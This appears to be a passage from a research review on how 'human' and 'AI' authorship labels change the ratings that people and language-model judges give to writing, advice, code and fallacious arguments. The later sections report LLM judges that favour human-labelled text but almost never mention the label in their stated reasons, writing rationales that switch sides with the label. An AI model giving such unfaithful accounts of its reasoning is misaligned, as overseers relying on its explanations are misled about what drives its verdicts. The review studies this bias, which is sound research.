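Many real texts have more than one author. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied such texts using true labels. Writers produced 407 short essays and stories by working alone, by having ChatGPT polish their draft, or by having ChatGPT write a draft and then directing its revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these texts from one to five stars, and about half of them learned how the texts had been written.

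In this experiment too, raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft, but learning that a writer had worked alone made no significant difference.

Ratings of the same ChatGPT-drafted essay also varied significantly more among people who knew that ChatGPT had drafted it than among people who did not. We would expect this if some raters mark AI text down and others don't. Suppose a share $p$ of raters deduct $c$ points when they see an AI label, but would otherwise rate like everyone else. The average falls by $pc$, and the variance rises by $p(1-p)c^2$. For example, if half of the raters deduct 0.6 points and the standard deviation without the label is 0.75, the average falls by 0.3 and the variance rises from 0.56 to 0.65. Researchers would then need about 16% more raters to estimate the average as precisely as before.

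Raters' confidence in their own writing accounts for some of the disagreement. Confident writers took 0.32 stars off essays they knew ChatGPT had drafted, compared with 0.23 for less confident writers. Confident writers also marked down stories with any AI help, while less confident writers did not do so significantly.

Labels also changed which essays ranked highest. When raters knew how the essays had been written, ChatGPT-drafted essays made up less of the top 10% and top 20%. The ranking of stories hardly changed.

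The largest body of evidence on labels and fiction comes from Raj, Berg and Seamans. Their March 2023 preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported two experiments with text from ChatGPT. In the first, 1,383 Americans read a piece of about 500 words on the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa and were told that either ChatGPT or "an author" had written it. The label made no significant difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In the second, 1,342 Americans read a poem on impermanence, regret or memory, and the AI label lowered all three ratings, by $d = 0.14$ to $0.18$.

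The team took this as a sign that people object to AI when a text seems distinctly human. The AI label appeared to lower ratings most for first-person poems, where it implies that a machine is describing its own regrets. Alternatively, the first experiment might have missed a small effect. With about 690 people per label, it would fail to detect a true $d$ of 0.15 about one time in five.

The team then continued until June 2024, running sixteen experiments. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) gives the total as 27,491 participants. Telling readers that AI had been involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5.0 on a seven-point scale would score about 4.7.

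Raj and his colleagues tried many ways to remove the penalty for AI-labeled text. They varied the point of view, emotional tone and form, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence. They had people read articles about how capable AI was, and they gave the AI a name and a gender. Dolan reports that none of this reliably reduced the penalty, so the early result about first-person poems did not hold generally. The penalty also appeared for prize-winning stories written by people.

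Readers who rate a text lower do not always treat it differently. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, describes an experiment in which 654 people read part of a short story under a human or an AI label. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing. Together with the saved links in Reis and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that labels can change ratings with little effect on behavior. Preference data consists of ratings, so it would still include the effect.

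### The label effect beside the effect of actual source

Several of these studies measured both effects on a five-point scale, so they are easy to compare. The table also includes the health answers from Sun and colleagues.

| Study | What people rated | Label effect, in points | Lead of the AI text, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy of replies to patients | 0.30 | 1.02 |
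| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, selected writers | Compassion of replies | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis volunteers | Compassion of replies | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Festor and colleagues | Quality of relationship advice | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in health answers | 0.13 | 0.24 |

In each row, the label effect is about 30% to 60% of the AI text's lead, so the AI text stays ahead even when both texts carry true labels. The label effects are also fairly modest in absolute terms. They are largest in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, where raters saw both labels at once. This fits the prediction from research on advisers that direct comparison increases resistance to AI.

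Four of the five rows in the table concern kindness or advice, where chatbots tend to write long, patient replies and people often write short ones, so the table does not show that people generally prefer AI writing. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the AI had hardly any lead over human writers, and in one task it only had to rewrite a paragraph that a person had already written. The label matters most when the texts are this close, because raters have little else to separate them. Developers who compare two strong models are often in the same position.

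### Which qualities a label changes

Labels seem to have less effect on qualities that readers can check for themselves. In Reis and colleagues' study, the label did not change whether readers said they understood the advice, which they could judge directly. It did change their ratings of reliability, which a layperson can't easily verify, and of empathy, which depends partly on what readers believe about the writer. Among the five qualities in Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the label changed ratings of trust the most and ratings of information quality the least.

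Reis and colleagues argue that people do not simply rate AI lower on everything. But Li and colleagues found something close to a halo effect, in which one impression influences judgments of everything else. When their raters learned that ChatGPT had written a draft, they tended to give lower marks for organization, originality and even grammar and vocabulary, although they could check the grammar of a 250-word essay themselves.

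The purpose of the rating may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' raters also decided whether each writer deserved a bonus, and the researchers suspect that raters gave less credit to people who had let ChatGPT do the work. If so, the ratings partly rewarded effort, whereas people rating medical advice have no writer to reward.

Dolan reports that readers saw AI stories as less authentic, and that this was the strongest explanation Raj and his colleagues could find for the lower ratings. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same people rated both authenticity and enjoyment after seeing the same label. A reader who disliked the idea of an AI author could have lowered both scores without one causing the other.

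Festor and colleagues measured three parts of empathy separately, asking whether a writer seemed to recognize the reader's feelings, to have been through something similar, and to care. AI advice scored higher on recognizing feelings and on caring, but not on shared experience. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasized sharing feelings and caring. An "AI" label contradicts a sentence such as "I know how that feels" much more directly than it contradicts an accurate description of the person's situation.

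### Whether shared authorship reduces the penalty

Reis and colleagues found that advice labeled "human + AI" did no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. It scored lower than advice with the physician label, by $d = 0.26$ on empathy and $d = 0.29$ on reliability. Raj and colleagues found that readers judged a story just as harshly whether AI had supposedly written it alone or a person had supposedly used AI as a tool to write it.

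Li and colleagues found that when ChatGPT had only polished a person's draft, telling raters so did not significantly lower their ratings of essays, but it did lower their ratings of stories.

The experiments' results are consistent with each other if ratings depend on who wrote the first draft. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, the joint label described a chatbot's answer that a doctor had revised and supplemented. This resembles the essays that ChatGPT drafted, which raters penalized. Readers of essays or medical advice may accept AI more easily as an editor than as an author. Readers of stories seem to object to both, perhaps because they value the wording as a person's work.

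This account rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. The obvious test would be to show people medical advice that a doctor had drafted and an AI had polished, but none of these experiments did that. Reis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a human and an AI working together much more once they were assured that the human would make the decisions. People might therefore respond better to a label that identifies who is responsible than to one that only lists two contributors.

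### Whether familiarity with AI reduces the penalty

If people mark AI text down because it is new to them, the penalty should be smaller among people who use AI often. In an early poetry experiment by Raj and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of first-person poems less among people who knew tools like ChatGPT well. That difference was only marginally significant, and familiarity had no consistent effect on the penalty across the full series of experiments.

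Li and colleagues found that which raters penalized ChatGPT's involvement most depended on what it had done. When it had written the draft, most of the penalty came from people who knew little about ChatGPT, who took 0.39 stars off essays and 0.28 off stories when they learned of its role. When it had only edited a story, the penalty came mainly from people who knew ChatGPT well, who took off 0.26 stars. Perhaps experienced users have a clearer idea of what ChatGPT's editing does to a story. The researchers split the raters into these groups after the fact, so the difference could also be chance.

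Attitudes toward AI predict ratings somewhat better than familiarity does. In both of Reis and colleagues' experiments, people who saw more opportunity in AI rated AI-labeled advice higher. Festor and colleagues found that these attitudes made a modest difference to ratings but did not change the overall pattern.

The penalty showed no sign of fading over the fifteen months of creative-writing experiments, which ended in June 2024. Festor and colleagues reported a small label effect in 2026, which could mean that readers have since become more relaxed about AI. The effect could equally be small because they chose texts that sounded human, or because they showed each person a single label. Repeating one of the older experiments now, with the same stories and labels, would separate these explanations.

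## Whether a label changes how well people catch errors

The gap between the scores a rater gives sound and flawed texts shows how well the rater tells them apart, and a label can change that gap. A lower score for AI-labeled text doesn't necessarily mean the rater is reading it more critically, because the rater may be taking a few tenths of a point off every text with that label, good or bad.

Suppose a correct answer averages 4.0 without a label and an answer with a mistake averages 3.0. If a label lowers both scores by 0.3, raters still score the correct answer a full point higher. If a label instead leaves the correct answer at 4.0 and raises the mistaken one to 3.7, raters have lost most of their ability to tell the two apart, although their average score has moved by about the same amount.

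For someone supervising AI, the gap between ratings of correct and mistaken answers matters more than a uniform penalty on answers labeled as AI. Developers mostly compare AI answers with each other, so a uniform penalty cancels out. If the label narrows the gap, raters choose the mistaken answer more often, and a reward model trained on their choices will score such mistakes too highly.

To measure whether a label changes how well people catch errors, researchers need to test both sound and flawed texts under every label. Many experiments report only an overall drop in ratings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels lowered belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, but those averages do not show whether people became better at separating true claims from false ones. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025),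 in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found a drop in perceived accuracy, with limited effects beyond it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, cite experiments in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false news headlines, which does not help readers find the false ones.

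### Logical fallacies under five labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Label Over Logic?*. They showed 505 Americans 32 news headlines, each with a reader's comment. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Fallacies suit this kind of experiment because readers can spot them without outside knowledge.

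Each participant saw only one source condition. The comments were labeled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they had no label. In fact, people had written all of them with AI assistance. For each article, the researchers showed a sound comment to some participants and a fallacious one to others. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5, and their confidence in that rating.

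| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The labels did not significantly change the ratings of sound comments, but fallacious comments scored almost a point higher with a human label than with no label. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 and varied independently, a rater would score a sound comment above a fallacious one about 85% of the time without a label and only 62% of the time with a human label.

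Fallacious comments scored 0.82 points lower with an AI label than with a human one, but readers who saw no label were at least as strict as those who saw the AI label. The gap therefore seems to come from the human label making readers less critical, rather than the AI label making them more critical.

The two labels for joint work had very different effects. When participants explained how they thought the comments had been written, they tended to describe "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas that AI had polished and "AI with human assistance" as AI's ideas that a person had checked. This fits the earlier evidence that ratings depend on who wrote the first draft. A flawed argument may therefore escape criticism if a person presents it as their own work with some AI help.

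Participants who saw either of the lenient labels spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds per comment. They were no less confident. Average confidence was between 3.78 and 3.95 in every group, for both sound and fallacious comments. Only the unlabeled group was significantly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones, and by only 0.11 points. Discarding low-confidence ratings would therefore not remove the errors that the human label caused.

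This result needs replicating because the effect on fallacious comments is about twice the largest label effect in the earlier studies of empathy and advice. The design may have made the effect larger. The instructions stated the source at the start and the same label appeared on all 32 comments, which made it hard to ignore. Participants had also just read a short introduction to logical fallacies, which probably made the unlabeled group unusually alert. Inattention to the label does not seem to be a problem, since 82% of participants correctly named their condition and the results were similar when Nahar and colleagues analysed only those participants.

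A more basic difficulty is that participants were not asked to point out fallacies. They might have noticed a weak argument whatever the label, but judged it more leniently in a stranger's comment than in a machine's. The shorter reading times suggest that people did check less, but they do not prove it.

### How three model judges scored the same comments

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments, labels and rating scales to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments for people and for each model.

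| Rater | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.47 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

No difference between labels was statistically significant for any model after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models' scores also stayed largely the same when the prompt asked them to reason step by step or to act as an expert in logic.

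"Largely stable" is a better description than "immune", because all three models scored sound comments 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with an AI label than with no label, and Claude's gap shrank by a third. With only 48 articles, the experiment could have missed real effects of that size.

A judge can be stable without being good at the task. People who saw no label separated sound comments from fallacious ones better than any of the models. The models did better only when the comments carried a human label or the label "human with AI assistance", because people did much worse under those labels. The models were also more confident than people, and Claude was slightly more confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones.

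People and models tended to miss different fallacies. People were most lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while models gave their highest scores to arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. A model judge could therefore catch some errors that people miss, even where its overall gap is smaller.

### When an AI label raised belief in false health posts

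In an experiment in China between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight posts. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that a Chinese fact-checking platform had debunked. Each post appeared either without a label or with a notice in red text that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

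The label in effect removed people's ability to tell accurate posts from false ones. The researchers estimated that it lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by 0.71 points, the opposite of what they had expected. Accurate posts scored about 0.84 points higher than false ones without the label but 0.09 points lower with it, and the latter difference was not significant.

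The effect varied with the topic. For food safety, the label raised belief in false posts by about one point among people with average attitudes toward AI. The overall estimate implies a much smaller rise, perhaps 0.4 points, for the posts on heart and eye health. Among people with more negative attitudes toward AI than average, the label still raised belief in false food safety posts, though by a smaller amount, 0.69 points. These people also marked down accurate posts more heavily.

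The choice of posts may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers used a pretest to pick false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 for credibility and accurate ones that scored above 3.5. If a label just makes readers unsure, their ratings should move toward the middle of the scale, and the false posts have further to rise than the accurate posts have to fall. The experiment also had only two false posts per topic, so one unusual post could affect the results considerably.

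### Persuasion, advice and code

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), the research on policy messages that Hedrih reported, appears at first to contradict both experiments. In 2024, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as coming from an "expert AI model", some as coming from a human policy expert, and some had no label. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after reading.

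The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the two groups with labels, 92.0% of participants believed the label. But the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The increase differed by about a tenth of a point between the AI-label group and the group with no label.

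A small label effect is still possible. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the AI label's disadvantage against the human label rose to 1.82 points ($p = 0.063$), nearly a fifth of the average persuasive effect. Older participants also reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Because both labels described the author as an expert, the results may not apply to a plain "AI-generated" label.

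The larger limitation for error-catching is that the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, so participants had no planted mistakes to find. The closest comparison is therefore with the sound comments in *Label Over Logic?*. Compared that way, the two studies agree, because those comments also scored about the same under every label.

In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a misleading, one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the case, but the byline named either ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy. Reading the case influenced people's later reasoning about the economy, and the byline made no significant difference. Unlike the people who rated comments for fallacies, these readers were not asked to judge the argument,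 so they may have been checking it too little for a human byline to reduce their checking further.

The researchers also tried warning readers with a passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it. Telling readers what was wrong with the text therefore worked better than making them distrust its source.

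In medical decisions too, a label can change how people rate advice without changing how well they catch its errors. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians diagnosed patients from X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong and was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, nor did it change how much harm the wrong advice did. But the radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from an AI.

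A 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found almost the reverse. The label barely changed ratings of the advice, but physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. All of the advice was correct, so physicians could be more accurate just by following it more often, and the result is not evidence that they would have caught an error.

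Physicians in the earlier experiment, who had seen some wrong advice, rated correct AI advice lower than physicians in the follow-up did. This suggests that seeing wrong advice also lowers people's opinion of an AI's correct advice, similar to what Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts. However, the two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways.

Software engineers are a useful comparison because they review code for errors as part of their job. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or senior engineer. Disclosing AI use changed neither the code's ratings nor the number of comments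 from reviewers. Code labeled as a senior engineer's received higher ratings, including for security, but about as many comments as code labeled as a junior engineer's.

This looks like a weaker version of the human label's effect on fallacious comments, since naming a reassuring author raised the ratings of faulty work. But the researchers did not count how many bugs the reviewers found, so nobody knows whether the senior title made reviewers miss errors or only raised their ratings. They also did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI disclosure. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so people less used to it might react differently. Spending more time on AI-labeled code would not necessarily help reviewers catch errors, since Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found that reviewers looked at it longer without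 scanning it more thoroughly.

### What could explain these results

None of these experiments found that AI labels widened the gap between the ratings of sound and flawed texts. The gap should widen if labels make people read more carefully, because flawed texts would lose points while sound ones kept theirs. In *Label Over Logic?* the gap was slightly narrower with an AI label than with no label, and in the health-post experiment it disappeared.

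Another possibility is that people rely on the label instead of checking the answer. Nahar and colleagues favor this explanation, arguing that fallacies are hard to spot and that people doing a demanding task fall back on cues such as whether the source seems credible. People may also expect machines to be objective and accurate, so an AI label makes a claim they cannot check seem more credible. The researchers who ran the health-post experiment suggest that this happened with the false posts. For the accurate posts, they suggest that readers who looked more closely were put off by a stereotype of AI as competent but cold. They proposed this account after their predictions had failed, so it needs a separate test.

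A simple model helps to separate these ideas. Suppose a rater's score is a mixture of two things:

$$\text{score} = w\,c + (1-w)\,e$$

Here $c$ is the score the rater would give from the content alone, $e$ is the score the rater expects work from this source to deserve, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the rater puts on the content. The gap between a sound text and a flawed one is $w(c_{\text{sound}} - c_{\text{flawed}})$, because $e$ cancels out. A label that changes only what people expect therefore shifts all scores equally, and the gap widens or narrows only if the label changes how much they rely on the content.

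If we treat the unlabeled scores in *Label Over Logic?* as judgments of content alone, the human label cut $w$, the weight on content, to $0.42/1.47$, or about 0.29, and the expected score $e$ is about 3.7. Raters acted as if most of their score came from an assumption that a person's comment would be fairly logical. Sound comments already scored about 3.7 without a label, so the human label hardly changed their scores, but it raised the scores of fallacious comments a lot.

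The same model can explain the health posts without two separate processes. If the AI label made people rely almost entirely on their expectations of AI, accurate and false posts would get nearly the same score, somewhere between the two unlabeled averages. Accurate posts would therefore fall and false ones would rise. The model does not explain why the label would have this effect in one experiment and not the other. It also predicts that people with more negative attitudes toward AI should score labeled accurate and false posts lower by the same amount. On food safety, both scores fell, but the score for false posts fell about three times as much. Some choice of $w$ and $e$ will fit any two averages, so the model describes these results but is not evidence for either explanation.

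Asking raters to mark the error as well as score the text would give better evidence. If raters who see a human label find as many fallacies as other raters but still give generous scores, they are being lenient, whereas if they find fewer, they are checking less. For the code reviews, it would be enough to count the planted bugs each reviewer found.

Researchers could also vary how easy the errors are to check. Anyone who redoes the sum can catch an arithmetic slip, but most readers cannot tell that a drug dose is wrong. If an AI label makes people expect accuracy, it should reduce how often they catch wrong doses much more than how often they catch slips. If it makes people read more carefully, they should catch more slips but not many more wrong doses.

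Paying raters for each error they correctly identify would help show whether they rely on the label to save effort or because they believe the source is reliable. Raters who use the label only to save effort should check more when money is at stake, and the gap should close. Payment gives those who believe the source is reliable less reason to change. Telling them how often the source makes mistakes should affect them more, especially if the researchers give the same error rate for the human and the AI.

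## How model judges respond to human and AI labels

When Nahar and colleagues asked three models to rate comments for logical fallacies, the labels barely changed the scores. In other experiments, model judges favored text with a human label, as people do, and in the largest direct comparison the models' preference was two and a half times as strong as people's. In some of these experiments, researchers also asked the models to explain each choice, which shows how they justify verdicts that depend on the label.

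### People and models choosing between the same texts

Haverals and Martin posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They picked thirty of Queneau's ninety-nine exercises, including a sonnet, a haiku and a version in Cockney dialect. They produced the rival texts by giving GPT-4 a plain version of the bus story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and kept whatever it wrote. Judges read a description of the style and chose the text that matched it better.

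Each of the 556 people judged five styles. The 13 models, from eight companies, judged the same sets three times. The researchers left GPT-4 off the panel so that it would not judge its own work. They ran the experiment between April and June 2025, so the models are now well behind the best available.

The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's text.

| Judges | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
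|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, the models chose the human's text and GPT-4's about equally often. With true labels, they chose GPT-4's text less than a third of the time, and with swapped labels almost two thirds of the time. The odds ratio between the true-label and swapped-label conditions was 4.21 for models and 1.75 for people.

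Labels shifted model judges' choices by roughly similar amounts in both directions. Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered the models' preference for GPT-4's texts by 19.6 points, and swapped labels raised it by 14.7. Every labeled pair had one human and one AI label, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the judges favored the human label or disfavored the AI label.

Labels shifted the judgments of all 13 models more than those of the average person. Cohen's $h$ was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 1.50 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for models. This matters when a single model replaces a crowd of raters, because some people in the crowd may ignore labels, while the model applies its own bias to every pair.

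People took about 90 seconds to reach a verdict with labels and 116 seconds without them, which suggests that some used the label to save effort. The label effect was largest among models for the Cockney and abusive versions, at 67 points, and among people for a version built on the sense of touch, at 33 points. Dropping any one style left the effect among models 2.3 to 2.7 times as large as among people, so the models' stronger reaction did not depend on a single style.

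*Exercises in Style* was probably in the training data of some of the models. Recognizing Queneau's text could have led a model to give less weight to a label saying that an AI wrote it, making the measured effect smaller than it would be for unfamiliar writing.

### Fourteen models as writers and judges

GPT-4 wrote all the AI texts in the first experiment, so the result might have been specific to that model. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had each of 14 models, including GPT-4, write a text in every one of the thirty styles. Every model then judged each of the 420 texts against Queneau's version under all three label conditions, which produced 17,596 usable choices.

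The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time in the blind condition, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The 25.8-point shift between true and swapped labels is smaller than in the first experiment but still almost twice the shift in people. It stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one model was left out, as a writer or as a judge.

Individual combinations of judge and writer varied far more, from a 6.7-point shift towards the AI label to a 70-point shift towards the human one. Each combination covers only thirty styles, so the 70-point shift is 21 choices, and the 6.7-point shift is only two and could easily be chance.

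The models' shift persisted under the plainer labels, so Queneau's fame does not explain it. Chance does not explain it either, because the shift persisted when the researchers repeated the plain-label test with temperature, the setting that controls how random the models' output is, at zero.

### Arguments that change sides with the label

One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Barbara Wright's English translation clearly matches the style better, since it never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times.

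With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's flawed version in 11 of 38 runs (28.9%). When the same text carried the human label, they chose it in 23 of 36 (63.9%). Among people, the share choosing it fell from 12 of 31 (38.7%) to 6 of 33 (18.2%), although with so few people that drop could be chance. Haverals and Martin conclude that the models relaxed their standards for a writer they took to be human.

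The models may instead have missed the mistakes. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, and they are known to be poor at tasks involving single letters. GPT-4o Mini falsely praised the flawed version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". A judge that cannot check a rule has little besides the label to base its rating on. But some rationales read like excuses. Mistral Medium, for instance, defended the flawed version because it "maintains better readability and coherence".

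The Cockney exercise has no such rule. Wright's version uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's uses mostly standard spelling with slang such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and 35 of 39 with swapped ones, while people's choices moved by only 11.6 points. The models praised Wright's spelling as a deep commitment to the accent when the labels were true, but when they were swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" and another model called it "caricatured".

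To find out how common such reversals were, the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of rationales from the second experiment. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, first with true labels and then with swapped ones. Without seeing the labels, three language models marked which of six kinds of argument each rationale used and which text the argument favored. The researchers counted a reversal only if at least two of the three models agreed on it.

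In 32.5% of the pairs, the judge chose a different text after the labels changed. Its arguments about rule-following, word choice and genre each switched sides about 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for natural voice, 13% for originality and 9% for clarity. In line with the low figure for clarity, Reis and colleagues found that labels did not change people's ratings of how easy medical advice was to understand.

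When an argument switched from one text to the other, it switched to the text with the human label in 85–97% of cases, depending on the kind of argument. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 98 pairs. They agreed well on whether a rationale discussed rules, word choice or clarity, but poorly on whether it discussed voice or originality, so the coding is less reliable for those last two.

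Almost all of these reversals occurred when the model's choice changed. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of the pairs with a changed choice, compared with about 1% of the others. This is unsurprising, because the models chose a text and then wrote a reason for choosing it. Haverals and Martin therefore treat the rationales as showing how the bias appears in a model's stated reasons, not how the model reached its decision. They did not ask people for reasons, so we do not know whether people's arguments would switch as often.

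### How rarely judges mention the label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges mention an authorship label in their reasons when it affects their choice. Mentioning it would make the reasons more useful to someone checking the judge. The study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. Six models chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. A sentence after the two texts stated who had supposedly written each one, for example a human author or a large language model.

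The researchers invented all the labels and showed each judge every pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. They calculated a verdict shift rate, meant to capture how often the swap changes the verdict, and a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change, but its tables report something slightly different:

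$$\text{shift} = r_{\text{human, LLM}} - r_{\text{LLM, human}}$$

Here $r_{\text{human, LLM}}$ is how often the judge picks the first text when the first is labeled human and the second is labeled LLM, and $r_{\text{LLM, human}}$ is how often it picks the first text when the labels are swapped. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o picked the first story 78% of the time with the labels in one order and 62% of the time with them in the other, a shift of 16 points. GPT-4o favored the first story either way, perhaps because of its position, and subtracting one rate from the other removes that preference.

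The reported figure is a net change, so it understates how many verdicts changed. If the swap moves 20 verdicts towards the human label and 4 away from it, the net shift is 16 but 24 verdicts changed. In Haverals and Martin's second experiment, the judges changed 32.5% of their choices, for a net shift of 25.8 points towards the human label. About 29% of choices therefore followed the human label when it moved, and about 3% moved away from it.

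The table shows the shift towards the text with the human label, in percentage points.

| Judge | Factual answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 11 |

Every model favored the human label on both kinds of text, and more so for stories. The average shift was about 9 points for factual answers and 21 or 22 for stories. A single 6-point shift on 100 pairs could be chance, but chance is unlikely to have shifted all six models the same way on both kinds of text. The shift may be larger for stories because they offer fewer facts to check. Alternatively, the two stories in a pair may have been closer in quality than the two answers, since a weak cue changes more verdicts when the choice is close.

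Marioriyad and colleagues describe an order of preference in which an expert label comes first, followed by human, LLM and unknown source. The evidence for putting the expert label first is limited, because the study tested it only with GPT-4o, on factual answers and against "unknown". The shift in that test was 18 points, compared with 7 for a plain human label. The LLM label beat "unknown" by only 2 to 4 points.

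The model judges almost never mentioned the source in their rationales. The share of rationales that did, or the acknowledgment rate, was zero for most combinations of model and text and never exceeded 2%. In the 2025 experiment, which used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was zero throughout. Gemma's 45-point shift on stories means that swapping the labels changed its verdict on at least 45 of 100 pairs. Its acknowledgment rate was 1.5%, but would have been at least 22.5% if Gemma had mentioned the label in just one of the two rationales for each of those pairs.

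The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructed the judges to consider "correctness and clarity" and to explain why the chosen response was better, which encourages reasons about the text. But under the same prompt, some judges still mentioned other labels. When the labels described one author as educated and the other as uneducated, Qwen3 mentioned this in 76% of its rationales for factual answers, and Gemma in 58%.

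A judge's mention of a label is also weak evidence that the label affected its verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Swapping labels and counting changed verdicts is therefore a much more reliable way to find out whether labels affect a judge than reading its rationales.

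### Trust ratings, eye movements and attention weights

Sun and colleagues looked for signs that the label influenced people and models before they gave a rating, using people's eye movements and the models' internal calculations. In a laboratory, 40 participants rated health answers labeled as written by a human or an AI. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated answers with the same labels.

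All eight models trusted an answer more when it had the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Like the people, the models also gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had written, whatever the label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which used texts matched for quality, scores followed the label and the actual source made no significant difference.

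The human label may have implied expertise as well as human authorship. According to the technical appendix, the screen named the source as "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence". GPT-4o's choices suggested that a label mentioning expertise has a stronger effect than one that just says "human". If so, a plain human label might have raised trust less.

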